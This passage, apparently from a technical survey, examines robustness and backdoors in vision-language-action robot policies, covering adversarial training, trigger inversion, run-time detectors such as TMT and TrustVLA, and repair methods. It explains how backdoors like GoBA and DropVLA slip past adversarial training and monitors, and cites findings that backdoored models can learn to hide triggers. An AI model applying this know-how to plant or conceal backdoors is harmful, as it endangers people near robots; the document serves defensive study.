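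Training π0 on more demonstrations did not close its gap with RobustVLA. On the first task, π0's success rate under disturbance rose from 37.5 percent with 25 demonstrations to 65.0 percent with 100, while RobustVLA reached 92.5 percent with 25. For a team that has to record every demonstration by hand, the extra computing for RobustVLA may well cost less than the extra recordings.

### Adversarial patches

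A sticker covers a small part of the image but can completely change the pixels there, so a limit of 8/255 per colour value doesn't describe it. In *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), Xu, Koh and colleagues studied patches of 50 by 50 pixels, about 5 percent of the camera image. Their attack patches, which disrupt the visual encoder's output, made OpenVLA fail in every simulated rollout. A patch of random noise reduced its average success rate from 74.7 to 53.3 percent.

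Their defence retrains only the visual encoder. It minimises

½ ‖E(v) − E₀(v)‖² + ½ ‖E(v ⊕ δ) − E₀(v)‖²

where E₀ is the original encoder, E is the new one, v is a clean image, and v ⊕ δ is the same image with a patch. The first term keeps the encoder's output on clean images as it was. The second trains the encoder to give the same output when a patch is present. Since the output keeps its old meaning, developers can put the new encoder back into the model without retraining the rest.

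The software improves the patch by one step at each update and starts again from random noise every 1,000 updates. This trains the encoder on weak and strong patches of many designs, so it is less likely to adapt to just one. It also takes less compute than attacking the full model, because the search doesn't run the much larger language backbone.

The next table shows OpenVLA's success rates before and after this training. UADA is an earlier patch attack that the training did not include.

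| LIBERO suite | No patch | Patch type used in training | UADA patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 85.9% → 82.1% | 0.0% → 60.6% | 1.1% → 34.6% |
| Object | 88.0% → 82.7% | 0.0% → 41.4% | 7.5% → 41.2% |
| Goal | 73.1% → 77.2% | 0.0% → 26.1% | 1.4% → 8.4% |
| Long | 51.9% → 51.0% | 0.0% → 8.8% | 0.4% → 2.6% |

The defence nearly eliminated the weakness to random patches, raising average success with such a patch to 72.9 percent. It helped against designed patches on short tasks but did little on long ones, where a single patch has more time to cause an unrecoverable mistake. Without a patch, the defence lowered average success by about 1.5 points.

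Xu, Koh and colleagues tested the defence only in simulation and only on OpenVLA, which uses a single camera. They also mention a possible side effect: if a patch happens to cover the object the robot needs, the encoder is trained to describe something that isn't visible in the image.

### A moved camera and a different starting position

Many ordinary changes are much larger than a patch. Moving the camera changes almost every pixel, usually by far more than 8 levels. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how well published policies cope with such changes. They moved and turned the camera, sometimes to twice its original distance from the scene. They also varied the colour, direction and shadows of the light, and the arm's starting joint angles.

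| Policy | Success, unchanged | New camera view | New lighting | New starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 1.1% | 4.4% | 4.1% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 79.6% | 6.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 85.8% | 37.2% |

OpenVLA-OFT and π0 lost much less performance than OpenVLA under new lighting, probably largely because they have a second camera on the wrist. It films the gripper and the object from close up, where a change in room lighting alters the picture less. Without the wrist camera, OpenVLA-OFT fell to 68.2 percent under new lighting and to 16.8 percent with a new camera view. Adding a camera may therefore protect a robot from some disturbances better than changing its training would.

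Fei and colleagues also trained on varied data without searching for worst cases. They fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful demonstrations that they had generated under changed conditions. On the finished benchmark, the success rate rose from 55.6 to 92.8 percent with a new camera view, but only from 21.7 to 30.3 percent with a new starting position.

The difference may be that after a camera move, the policy has to recognise a familiar situation in an unfamiliar picture, but the correct movement stays the same. An arm that starts in a different position needs a different movement. Adversarial training in its usual form keeps the demonstrated action as the target, so it would teach the wrong movement in this case, however large the perturbations it allows.

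### The cost to ordinary performance

Early results with robots were discouraging. For a 2021 paper, Lechner and colleagues built a wheeled robot that followed a person and obeyed hand gestures. One network recognised the gestures, and another steered using distance readings from a laser scanner.

Researchers trained three versions of the gesture network, on images altered by at most 0, 1 and 2 colour levels, which are changes too small for people to see. The versions' accuracy on clean images was 98.4, 92.8 and 71.9 percent respectively. In seven test scenarios of normal use, the first two versions each wrongly switched the robot on or off twice, and the third did so 18 times.

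The researchers trained the steering network with the stricter method, which gives a guaranteed bound. The rule barred the robot from driving forward when the scanner detects something within 20 centimetres. The ordinary network handled all seven scenarios, but an attack on its readings could make it drive forward with a large object 10 centimetres ahead. Networks trained on three increasingly strict versions of the rule resisted such attacks but handled five, four and none of the scenarios, respectively.

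In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) tested whether newer methods changed this conclusion. They trained 456 models on driving, robot navigation and gesture recognition, using larger networks, vision transformers (the type of network OpenVLA's encoders use) and improved training procedures. These methods helped, especially in combination, but the loss in ordinary accuracy was still about ten times as large as the improvement. None of the adversarially trained driving models, which were trained on summer and winter data, could cope with autumn or night.

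Developers can now do better than those results. RobustVLA's success rate on clean inputs fell by only half a percentage point, and OpenVLA's fell by about one and a half points with a new encoder. Both methods start from a capable pretrained model and add a loss term that protects its normal behaviour. Larger networks also seem to suffer less from adversarial training, and VLAs have hundreds of millions or billions of weights, compared with 0.4 to 7.7 million for the networks in the driving test.

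The choice of limit still affects performance. When Guo and colleagues raised RobustVLA's action limit from 0.03 to 0.06, clean success fell from 95.5 to 93.9 percent, while success under disturbed actions stayed at about 53 percent.

### Policies that stop using colour

A small drop in a benchmark score can hide a serious loss of ability. In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) trained SmolVLA, a small VLA, to withstand a coloured spotlight. They used the common technique of randomly changing the hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness of the training images.

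In simulation on LIBERO-Object, the worst spotlight the researchers could find reduced the ordinary policy's success rate from 89.4 percent to zero, while the hardened policy succeeded in 93.2 percent of rollouts under the same kind of attack. Without the spotlight, the hardened policy did as well as the ordinary one.

Then the researchers removed all colour from the images. The ordinary policy's success rate fell to 10.0 percent, but the hardened policy's stayed at 90.5 percent. The hardened policy had learned to ignore colour, and LIBERO had not revealed this because few of its tasks require a robot to tell apart objects that differ only in colour.

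The researchers asked a real robot arm to grasp either a red or a blue ball of the same shape. Under normal lighting, the hardened policy succeeded in 48.8 percent of trials, compared with 78.8 percent for the ordinary one. About 90 percent of the hardened policy's failures came from grasping the wrong ball. A robot with this defect could pass a lighting test and still hand someone a pill of the wrong colour.

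Watanabe and colleagues' remedy, ChromaGuard, varies the same properties except hue. With it, SmolVLA picked the correct ball in 95.0 percent of trials under normal light and 88.8 percent under the spotlight. The researchers call the method adversarial training, but they replaced the worst-case search with random sampling because the search would have taken too much computation. π0.5 often confused the colours before any hardening, and ChromaGuard raised its success only from 47.5 to 51.3 percent.

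A policy can appear robust to changes in language because it ignores its instruction. Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction on LIBERO-Object, and its success hardly changed. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero because the arm still tended to go for the original one. Ignoring the instruction could partly explain RobustVLA's better results with reworded instructions, so a developer should also check that the robot acts differently when the instruction's meaning changes.

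### Why a backdoor can survive

Adversarial training is poorly suited to removing backdoors. A trigger is also an input that causes a large error, but the training searches only close to the recorded inputs, and a trigger is usually far from them. A white patch on a grey table can change colour values by more than 100 levels, while RobustVLA's worst-case search allows changes of at most 8. No setting of that search can produce the box that triggers GoBA, and changing pixels can't reproduce a trigger that is an added word in the instruction or a particular starting position of the arm.

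The three-input policy from earlier shows a second obstacle. Suppose it has a fourth input, normally 0, and an attacker has added the term 10 × max(0, x₄ − 0.9). Setting x₄ to 1 shifts the action by 1.0, almost thirty times the largest shift the search found before. With a limit of 0.01, the search can't raise x₄ enough to activate the extra term, so the worst shift it finds is still 0.035. A larger limit wouldn't necessarily help, because the term is flat until x₄ reaches 0.9, and the gradient at 0 therefore doesn't direct the search to change x₄.

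Real backdoors may not be perfectly flat, and a random start could find one by luck. The patch training by Xu, Koh and colleagues has the best chance of the methods above, because it allows any colours within its square. It could still miss a trigger that depends on an exact pattern or place, and it can't find one made of words. Nobody appears to have tested their method or RobustVLA on a backdoored policy.

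The guarantees of stricter training also apply only inside the regions used for training. A theorem that Lechner and colleagues proved in 2021 limits the average error there. They did not discuss backdoors, but the theorem would not cover a trigger outside those regions.

Adversarial training on poisoned demonstrations could strengthen a backdoor, because the objective treats every demonstrated action as correct, including the attacker's. If a poisoned recording shows the trigger and a harmful movement, training on slightly altered copies teaches the policy to make that movement even when the trigger looks a little different. Developers should clean the demonstrations before adversarial training.

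Hubinger and colleagues found in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that adversarial training could teach a backdoored language model to recognise its trigger more precisely while keeping the harmful behaviour. But Price and colleagues later found in *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024) that ordinary safety training could remove backdoors from smaller models when the triggers were recent news headlines.

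If the search does uncover a harmful behaviour, developers can keep the inputs that caused it as examples for unlearning. If they know the trigger, they can also train the policy to act correctly when it appears, which is one form of purification. Both methods require developers to first find an input that sets off the behaviour.

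## Testing a trained policy for backdoors

Adversarial training seldom uncovers a hidden trigger, so developers need other ways to check a trained policy for backdoors. They can examine the weights to try to work out which input would set off harmful behaviour, or monitor the policy's internal activity for anything abnormal while the robot runs. Examining the weights could expose an unsuspected trigger, but nobody appears to have shown that this works on a VLA. Run-time detectors catch backdoors in VLAs, but only when the trigger is in front of the robot.

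### Statistics of the weights

Much of the evidence on examining weights comes from TrojAI, a programme announced in 2019 by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. Its organisers built models with and without backdoors, and teams competed to tell them apart. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a fast approach called weight analysis, which never runs the suspect model. Software computes simple statistics on each layer's weights, such as their mean, spread and histogram. A classifier trained on many models known to be clean or backdoored then uses these statistics to predict whether the suspect model has a backdoor.

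A backdoor in an image classifier can show up in the weights of the last layer. The classifier has to assign any image that contains the trigger to the attacker's target class, so the weights leading to that class often have an unusually large sum.

Weight analysis suits small models better than VLAs. It needs a reference collection of clean and backdoored models, which would be expensive to build from policies with billions of weights. Reese and colleagues also found that the statistical traces of a backdoor get weaker in large, complex networks. Even when the analysis is correct, it gives only the probability that a model has a backdoor and doesn't identify the trigger, which a developer could use to confirm the finding or remove the behaviour.

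A checksum is much simpler and catches some tampering. If the original developer publishes one, comparing it with the downloaded file's checksum shows whether the file has changed since release. This gives no protection if the published file already contained the backdoor.

### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion starts from a harmful output and searches for the input that causes it. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, describes a well-known version for image classifiers, Neural Cleanse, as a search for the smallest change that reliably produces a chosen wrong label. For a target label t, the search solves

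min over m, p of E [ L( f( (1 − m) · x + m · p ), t ) ] + λ ‖m‖₁

where f is the classifier, x is a clean image, p is a pattern of colours, and m is a mask that sets where the pattern covers the image. The penalty L is small when the classifier answers t. The last term penalises large masks, and λ sets how strongly. The classifier's weights stay fixed, and gradient descent adjusts only the pattern and the mask. A single pattern has to work on all the clean images in the sample.

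The software repeats the search for every label. Suppose a classifier recognises ten kinds of object. For nine labels, the smallest successful pattern covers about 100 pixels, but for "aeroplane" it covers only 9. This gap suggests that somebody trained the classifier to use a shortcut to "aeroplane", and the 9-pixel pattern shows roughly what the trigger looks like.

Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the TrojAI competitions, especially as the models got larger. They score detectors by AUC, the chance that a random backdoored model receives a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In the five rounds on image classification, the best AUCs from trigger inversion were between 0.86 and 0.93.

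In two other rounds, which were closer to robotics, a simulated agent had to cross a grid of squares to a goal without stepping into lava. In one of these rounds, the trigger was a cross of five lava squares, a pattern that could also arise by chance, and backdoored agents walked into the lava when they saw it. Trigger inversion reached an AUC of 1.00 in both rounds. But these agents saw only a seven-by-seven block of squares described by small whole numbers, so there were far fewer possible triggers to search than in a camera image.

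### Why actions are harder to invert than labels

Testers can try each label in a short list, but a robot's policy has too many possible actions to try one by one. OpenVLA picks one of 256 bins for each of seven numbers, which gives 256⁷ possible actions, about 72 quadrillion. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* also describes policies that produce continuous values, either directly or through a flow model, and these have infinitely many possible actions.

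The harmful action also changes with the scene. An arm with the GoBA backdoor moves left if the box is on the left and right if it is on the right, so a search for an input that always causes the same movement would miss the backdoor. The tester would have to describe the attacker's goal before searching. Language models pose a similar problem. The method in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) needs a candidate harmful response before it can look for short word sequences that produce that response.

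One TrojAI team avoided this guess with BAIT, a method that looks for the attacker's target text instead of the trigger. A language model trained to answer a trigger with a fixed sentence tends to complete that sentence when given its first word, even without the trigger. BAIT tries every token as the first word and looks for continuations with suspiciously high probability. Reese and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.98 for BAIT, compared with 0.61 for methods that search for the trigger and the target text together.

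Some of the models in that test were 7-billion-weight versions of Llama 2, like OpenVLA's language backbone, so size alone doesn't rule out inversion for VLAs. BAIT depends on a fixed target, though. It might be adaptable to a backdoor that always replays the same recorded movements, but GoBA has no fixed sequence to find.

Harm from a robot also takes time to show. *PolicyCleanse* (2022), which studies agents trained by trial and error to compete against an opponent, reports that a triggered agent is hard to recognise from its first step. The difference became clear in the reward accumulated over about 40 steps or more. Testing one candidate trigger on a robot could therefore require a long simulation, whereas a classifier gives its answer in one pass. A VLA trained by imitation also has no reward to add up.

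The trigger may be split between the image and the instruction, as in DropVLA. TIJO, another method from the TrojAI programme, searches for both parts at once in models that answer questions about pictures. It raised the AUC from 0.6 to 0.92 for backdoors that need both parts, but it tries every possible answer as the target. Longer trigger phrases are harder to recover than single words. In *CSO-LLM* (2026), several older methods sometimes recovered the one-token trigger "mb" from a language model but did much worse on "Tell me seriously".

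A search could find a patch that ruins the task even in a policy that has no backdoor. The adversarial patches designed by Xu, Koh and colleagues made an untampered OpenVLA model fail in every simulated rollout. Testers would need to know how large a patch it takes to disrupt a clean policy and look for one that is much smaller. Reese and colleagues describe similar weaknesses in clean classifiers as "natural" trojans, which arise when a model learns a misleading shortcut from its data, such as associating cows with grass.

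A defender could search for a change in the policy's internal features instead of its actions. *InverTune* (2025) does this for CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and usually recovers a trigger within a few hundred steps. OpenVLA's SigLIP encoder is a similar model. Because the BadVLA backdoor is in the part of the policy that processes images, such a search might find its trigger, but the defender would still have to distinguish the trigger from an ordinary adversarial patch.

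As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of trigger inversion on a VLA. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists PolicyCleanse as a backdoor defence, but PolicyCleanse's developers tested it on simulated bodies in the MuJoCo physics engine. *TMT* compares its detector with ten existing methods, none of which uses inversion.

### Watching the policy while it runs

A run-time detector relies on the policy processing a triggered input differently from an ordinary one, so it doesn't need a guess about the trigger or the attacker's goal. In *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024) found that the internal activations of an agent playing the video game Breakout changed when a trigger appeared, even if the trigger blended into the game. They proposed a detector trained only on examples of clean play.

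STRIP, an older detector for image classifiers, instead blends each incoming image with several random ones and checks how much the model's output varies. Blending usually changes the label of an ordinary image, but a triggered image tends to keep the attacker's label because the trigger remains visible. This reasoning is weaker for robots, since a triggered policy may produce a different action at every moment. STRIP also has to run the policy several times for each camera image, which was too slow for the real robot in *TMT*.

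### How TMT works

TMT, a detector published in October 2026, examines the tokens that enter the policy's language backbone and how they change from one layer to the next. The developer first runs the suspect policy without a trigger on a few tasks and records its internal activity. These benign rollouts may include failures, but the developer has to be sure that no trigger was present, because otherwise the detector would treat the backdoor as normal.

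To check the incoming tokens, TMT uses a flow model, a network trained to separate data from random noise. Let X be the tokens at one moment, written as N lists of d numbers. During training, the software mixes them with noise ε in a random proportion t:

Z = (1 − t) X + t ε

A network f then learns to predict ε − X from the mixture, together with c, the average of the tokens from the previous moment at which the policy chose its actions. When t is 0, the mixture is simply X. The noise averages to zero and the network has no way of knowing it, so its best prediction is −X. Adding X to the prediction should therefore give almost nothing, and what remains is the suspicion score:

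s = ‖ X + f(X, 0; c) ‖² / (N d)

For example, suppose X consists of two numbers, 2 and −1. If this input is familiar, the network might predict −1.9 and 1.1. Adding these to X gives 0.1 and 0.1, and the score is 0.01. For an unfamiliar input of 5 and 3, the network might predict −3 and −1. The sums are then 2 and 2, and the score is 4.

The other part of TMT follows the tokens through the backbone. If H_ℓ denotes the tokens at layer ℓ, the change to the next layer is

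Δ_ℓ = ( H_{ℓ+1} − H_ℓ ) / σ_ℓ

where σ_ℓ adjusts for the fact that some layers normally change the tokens more than others. A second network learns to predict this change from H_ℓ. The score is the average error over the tokens with the largest errors, so that a disturbance in a few image patches doesn't disappear among hundreds of normal ones.

The developer uses further benign rollouts to set the alarm thresholds. For the incoming tokens, the threshold is the 99th percentile of the highest scores from each rollout, plus a margin based on how much those scores vary. The software uses the highest scores because one alarm at any moment flags the whole rollout. For the changes between layers, it calculates how often benign rollouts score at least as high as the current score, and raises an alarm if this happens less often than a preset limit. Either check can raise the alarm on its own.

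TMT monitors only one pair of layers, which it chooses after the token check flags a rollout on a familiar task. If the changes between layers are also abnormal, TMT selects the pair that deviates most from the benign references. Nobody has to label the rollout as malicious, but a trigger has to appear once on a familiar task before the layer check can be used on new tasks.

### TrustVLA

Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TrustVLA*, also look inside the policy, but they measure how uncertain it is about each part of the image. At every layer, their software passes each token's internal state through the language model's output layer, as if to predict the next word. It adds up the exponentials of the resulting word scores to get a total E and computes

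u = V / ( E + 2V )

where V is the size of the vocabulary. A high E means low uncertainty u. In ordinary scenes, u varies across the image, but with the backdoors they studied it became almost uniform in the later layers when the trigger appeared. The detector combines this loss of variation with two other signs of abnormal processing, and it takes its threshold from clean rollouts.

After an alarm, TrustVLA searches for the trigger by temporarily hiding small regions of the image, covering at most 16 of its 256 patches, and checking whether the suspicion score returns to normal. If it does, TrustVLA paints over the region and passes the repaired image to the policy. Li and colleagues repair images in a similar way but locate the suspicious patches by their abnormal attention patterns.

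On OpenVLA and LIBERO, the method detected 1,989 of 2,000 rollouts with a BadVLA trigger and all 2,000 with INFUSE, a backdoor that survives later training on clean data. It raised no alarms in 2,000 clean rollouts for either attack. Painting over the BadVLA trigger increased the success rate from zero to between 84.0 and 97.6 percent, depending on the suite.

Fu and colleagues also tried BadVLA on a real arm running π0.5, with a purple block as the trigger and 30 rollouts per condition on each of two tasks. The block reduced the number of successful rollouts from 17 to 1 on one task and from 28 to 1 on the other. The defence raised these numbers to 15 and 24.

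These are strong results for backdoors that make the robot fail. The method is meant for triggers that occupy a small, distinct part of the image, including physical objects. Fu and colleagues make no claim about triggers made of words.

### Results on unfamiliar tasks

A robot often has to do tasks that its developers didn't record for the detector. To imitate this, *TMT* trained each detector on benign rollouts from three LIBERO-10 tasks and tested it on other tasks, using OpenVLA-OFT with each of three backdoors. The comparison includes ReDiffuser and FIPER, which come from research on judging whether a robot's behaviour is reliable or about to fail. Each cell gives the share of triggered rollouts detected, then the share of benign rollouts that caused a false alarm.

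| Detector | BadVLA | GoBA | DropVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| TMT | 100% / 0.57% | 83.4% / 8.57% | 73.6% / 0% |
| TrustVLA | 100% / 0.57% | 18.0% / 50.86% | 0.4% / 0.4% |
| ReDiffuser | 100% / 4.0% | 15.1% / 0.29% | 22.8% / 0% |
| FIPER | 0% / 1.71% | 5.1% / 1.14% | 26.0% / 0% |
| STRIP | 22.6% / 0% | 4.0% / 0% | 0.8% / 2.0% |

TMT clearly leads on GoBA and DropVLA, but the paper calls the comparison post hoc. That term normally means researchers chose an analysis after collecting the data, which leaves room for choices that favour the new method. TMT's developers also adapted all the rival detectors themselves.

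These results depend heavily on the first incident. On unfamiliar tasks, the token check alone detected only 0.57 percent of GoBA rollouts and 15.2 percent of DropVLA rollouts. Almost all the detections there came from the layer check, which relies on that earlier incident. A tester who has never set off the backdoor on a familiar task should therefore not expect the rates in the table. The exception is BadVLA, for which the token check alone caught every triggered rollout.

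The detector raised no false alarms for DropVLA, but its true false-alarm rate may not be zero. The percentages are consistent with a test of 250 benign rollouts, and a detector with a true false-alarm rate of 1 percent would raise no alarms in a test of that size about one time in twelve.

Recording more tasks helps considerably. With benign rollouts from every task, TMT detected 95.4 percent of GoBA rollouts, with false alarms on 0.6 percent of benign ones. It also detected every DropVLA rollout, with 1.25 percent false alarms. Some simpler detectors improved even more. STRIP, for example, went from detecting 4.0 percent of GoBA rollouts to 80.4 percent, with 3.0 percent false alarms. Its AUC was already 0.94 on unfamiliar tasks, so it ranked triggered rollouts above benign ones fairly well, but the threshold from the three familiar tasks was too high. A developer who knows which tasks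 the robot will do should record benign rollouts of all of them.

Alarms can also come too late to prevent an accident. On unfamiliar tasks, TMT detected GoBA almost at once, but its alarm for DropVLA came on average 5.68 policy queries after the trigger. Each query produces a short sequence of actions, so the gripper may have dropped its load by then. This delay matters less in testing before release, when the developer can still learn from a late alarm that something is wrong.

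The real-robot test used π0.5 with GoBA. The researchers trained the detectors on benign rollouts of two pick-and-place tasks and tested them on two others, with 30 rollouts per task. TMT detected every triggered rollout and raised no false alarms. RND, a much simpler method that measures how unfamiliar the robot's state is, did the same. In simulation, RND had caught only 0.57 percent of GoBA rollouts on unfamiliar tasks, so the real-robot test was probably too easy, as well as too small, to show which method is better. Even with 60 benign rollouts, a detector with a true false-alarm rate of 5 percent would have about a one-in-twenty chance of raising no false alarms.

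Attackers can also design backdoors to evade detection. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* mentions strategies developed specifically to evade trigger inversion, and Reese and colleagues warn that attackers can evade weight analysis too.

### Disruptive and goal-directed backdoors

BadVLA is easy to detect partly because of how it works. *BadVLA* explains that the attack's training pushes the internal features of triggered images away from those of clean ones. The rest of the policy was never trained on such features, so the arm moves incoherently. A detector trained to recognize normal activity can flag both the strange features and the strange movements.

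Under GoBA, the arm approaches an object, grips it, carries it and puts it down just as it does in an ordinary task. The only error is the choice of object, which shows up only when somebody compares the movement with the instruction. ReDiffuser caught every BadVLA rollout but only 15.1 percent of GoBA's.

New tasks make the problem worse because they also involve unfamiliar objects and movements. If a detector's data only shows a robot handling soup tins, a legitimate reach for a coffee pot may look as unusual as a triggered reach for the toxic box. Any threshold that catches the reach for the box would then also stop the robot from reaching for the pot.

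On GoBA, TrustVLA flagged benign rollouts more often than triggered ones, at 50.86 percent versus 18.0 percent. Unfamiliar tasks explain only part of this. When the detector had benign rollouts from every task, false alarms fell to 22.2 percent, but detection hardly changed, at 18.6 percent. The GoBA trigger is a physical object, a type of trigger that Fu and colleagues set out to cover. In their own simulated tests, both backdoors reduced task success to zero, and the signs of abnormal processing they found there may not appear when the robot competently pursues another goal.

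DropVLA falls between the two because the robot performs a normal action, opening the gripper, at the wrong moment. The failed grasps that follow may eventually look abnormal, which could explain why FIPER caught 26.0 percent of these rollouts but took 49 queries on average.

### How many alarms are real

A detection rate of 83.4 percent sounds useful, but triggers should be rare in ordinary operation. Suppose a trigger appears in one rollout in 1,000 and the detector performs as TMT did on GoBA and unfamiliar tasks. Out of 100,000 rollouts, 100 contain the trigger and 99,900 do not. The detector catches about 83 of the triggered ones and raises false alarms in about 8,560 of the others. The share of alarms that are real is

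83 / (83 + 8,560) ≈ 0.0096

or about 1 percent. A robot that makes 1,000 attempts a day would stop about 86 times a day for no reason, and its operators might soon ignore the alarm or switch it off.

At the rates TMT achieved after seeing every task, about 95 of the 100 triggered rollouts and about 600 benign ones would cause an alarm, so roughly one alarm in seven would be real. Lowering the false-alarm rate therefore matters more here than catching the last few triggered rollouts.

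Alarms are more likely to be real during testing because testers can make triggers more common by placing suspicious objects in the scene. If one staged scene in 20 contained the trigger, about a third of the alarms would be real, even with the weaker detector.

Testers can also check an alarm by repeating the scene without the suspicious object. The alarm should stop if the object caused it, but recur if the cause was an unfamiliar task. Repeating the scene unchanged would help less, because an unfamiliar task will probably trigger the detector every time.

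### Staging the trigger before release

A run-time detector gives no warning about a backdoor that stays dormant throughout testing. Some triggers are ordinary enough that testers might never think of them. *FlowHijack* (2026) gives the examples of an upturned cup in a kitchen and an open drawer at a desk. If an upturned cup appears in one scene in 500, a test of 200 ordinary rollouts has a 33 percent chance of including it. A detector that catches 83.4 percent of triggered rollouts would have about a 28 percent chance of catching the trigger at least once in that test.

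Developers can improve these odds by varying the scenes. They can turn objects over, open drawers, add household items and labels, reword instructions and start the arm from unusual positions. Since TMT learns its layer from an incident on a familiar task, it makes sense to try these variations first on tasks that have benign recordings. But the number of combinations grows quickly. Choosing one each from 100 objects, 20 words and 10 starting positions gives 20,000 combinations, and a trigger may also depend on where the object lies.

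The detector still makes such a search more productive. LIBERO's success check doesn't distinguish triggered failures from ordinary ones, but a detector can flag a suspicious rollout among thousands for someone to watch, and TrustVLA can sometimes mark the part of the image responsible. The developer can then repeat the scene with and without the suspected object until the trigger is clear. The developer can also use those pairs of scenes as training data for purification, which *TMT* tests as well.

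## Removing a backdoor from the weights

A developer who finds signs of a backdoor can repair the policy or replace it, and the choice depends mainly on whether they know the trigger. In the one published attempt to train VLAs to ignore a known trigger, the policies regained almost all of their lost performance. No repair that researchers have tried on VLAs works reliably when the trigger is unknown.

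### Fine-tuning a suspect policy on clean data

The simplest response to an unknown trigger is to discard the policy. Without the trigger, a developer can't measure the attack success rate, and so can't tell whether a repair worked. But discarding the policy throws away useful training, possibly because of a false alarm, and a replacement from the same supplier could have the same backdoor.

A developer who wants to keep the policy can continue training it on demonstrations they trust. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey, explains that the model may forget the backdoor as its weights change, because the clean data never contain the trigger. However, the training objective does not penalise the backdoor. In the earlier example of a four-input policy, the attacker's extra term is zero whenever x₄ is 0, so training on clean demonstrations in which x₄ is always 0 would never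 change that term. In a real network, the backdoor shares weights with ordinary behaviour, so fine-tuning can damage it, but only as a side effect.

*BadVLA* tested whether fine-tuning on new tasks removes its own backdoor. The researchers planted the backdoor in a policy for one LIBERO suite, fine-tuned that policy on the other three, and repeated the process for each suite. The policies learned the new tasks, with clean success rates of 70.0 to 100 percent, but the reported attack success rates were 71.2 to 100 percent.

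The paper's formula also falls when a policy loses clean success, so the lower figures don't mean that the backdoor had weakened. In ten of the twelve combinations, the published figure equals the share of clean success that the policy retained, so the robot can't have completed any tasks with the trigger present. In the other two, the formula caps the figure at 100 percent, so the robot could have completed at most about 5 percent of tasks with the trigger present.

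Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Inject Once Survive Later* that a backdoor planted in a base model before release can survive a user's fine-tuning on clean data. They also retested the BadVLA backdoor by planting it in a base model, and it lost much of its strength after fine-tuning on clean demonstrations. The table shows average task success after fine-tuning.

| Test of the BadVLA backdoor | Success without trigger | Success with trigger |
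|---|---|---|
| *BadVLA*, OpenVLA on LIBERO | 90.7% | About 0% |
| Zhou, Wei and colleagues, OpenVLA on LIBERO | 87.1% | 62.2% |
| Zhou, Wei and colleagues, π0.5 on LIBERO | 88.5% | 48.6% |
| Zhou, Wei and colleagues, real arm | 28.0% | 19.0% |

Zhou, Wei and colleagues argue that the original attack assumes an attacker who can influence the user's fine-tuning. The results may also differ because the researchers trained different weights. The BadVLA backdoor is in the part of the policy that processes images, and fine-tuning can't remove it if the developer freezes that part, as many do to save memory. Even in the more favourable tests on LIBERO, the trigger lowered the success rate by 25 to 40 percentage points, so clean fine-tuning had weakened the backdoor but had not removed it.

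*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) tested clean fine-tuning on vision-language models, which answer in text. In the open model LLaVA, five of six backdoors still had attack success rates above 83 percent on an image-description test. In Qwen3-VL, clean fine-tuning cut one backdoor's success rate to 0.2 percent, but the model's score on ordinary questions about images fell from 83.56 to 8.66.

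### Pruning, resetting and recovering the trigger

Pruning deletes neurons from the model. In its classic form, the developer runs the model on clean inputs, records each neuron's average activation, and deletes the least active neurons first, because some of them may respond only to the trigger. According to *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, pruning alone can't remove the backdoor without significantly reducing ordinary performance. Fine-pruning therefore adds fine-tuning on clean data after pruning, and the survey reports that this combination can work.

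Removing a backdoor by targeting its neurons may work less well on robots. The GoBA backdoor relies on ordinary reaching and gripping, so it probably shares many neurons with normal tasks and has few of its own.

The published test on VLAs is discouraging but doesn't settle the question. *State Backdoor*, which uses the arm's starting position as the trigger, pruned up to 10 percent of the model. The attack success rate stayed above 90 percent throughout, while ordinary performance got worse. However, the test removed neurons with large weights instead of inactive ones. That is closer to Channel Lipschitzness Pruning, a method described in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025). The method treats large weights as a sign that a neuron reacts strongly to the trigger. A developer who knows the trigger can instead measure each neuron's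 activation with and without it.

Resetting parts of the model has also failed. Fu and colleagues reset 20 percent of the modules (named groups of weights) in policies with the BadVLA backdoor. With the trigger present, task success stayed at zero on three LIBERO suites and reached 0.4 percent on the fourth. When Zhou, Wei and colleagues tried the same defence on their own backdoor, the attack success rate fell only from 95.3 to 90.4 percent.

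A defender can also try to recover the trigger and then fine-tune the policy against it. Li and colleagues included one such method, BTI-DBF(P), as a baseline in real-robot experiments with OpenVLA and another VLA, DexGraspVLA. On OpenVLA, it reduced the average attack success rate from 93 to 62 percent, while the clean success rate fell from 82.5 to 75.0 percent. The test was small, with 30 trials per task, but it shows that trigger inversion can be applied to a VLA, though not yet with much success.

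*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* describes the most promising repair that doesn't require knowing the trigger. The method briefly fine-tunes a copy of the model on 64 clean samples and uses the copy as a stand-in for an untampered model. It then removes from the weights the directions (patterns across many weights) that the backdoor has taken over. Attack success fell to 0 percent in every setting, usually with no loss of ordinary performance. Nobody appears to have tried this method on a robot's policy.

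### Self-distillation with a known trigger

A developer who knows the trigger can show it to the policy during training with the correct response. This is easy for an image classifier. The defender adds the trigger to images and trains on their correct labels, as *Selective Amnesia* (2022) describes. For a robot, somebody has to supply the correct movement at every moment. *PolicyCleanse* finds replacement actions by maximising the agent's future reward, or takes them from an untampered agent. But a VLA trained by imitation has no reward, and its developer may have no untampered copy.

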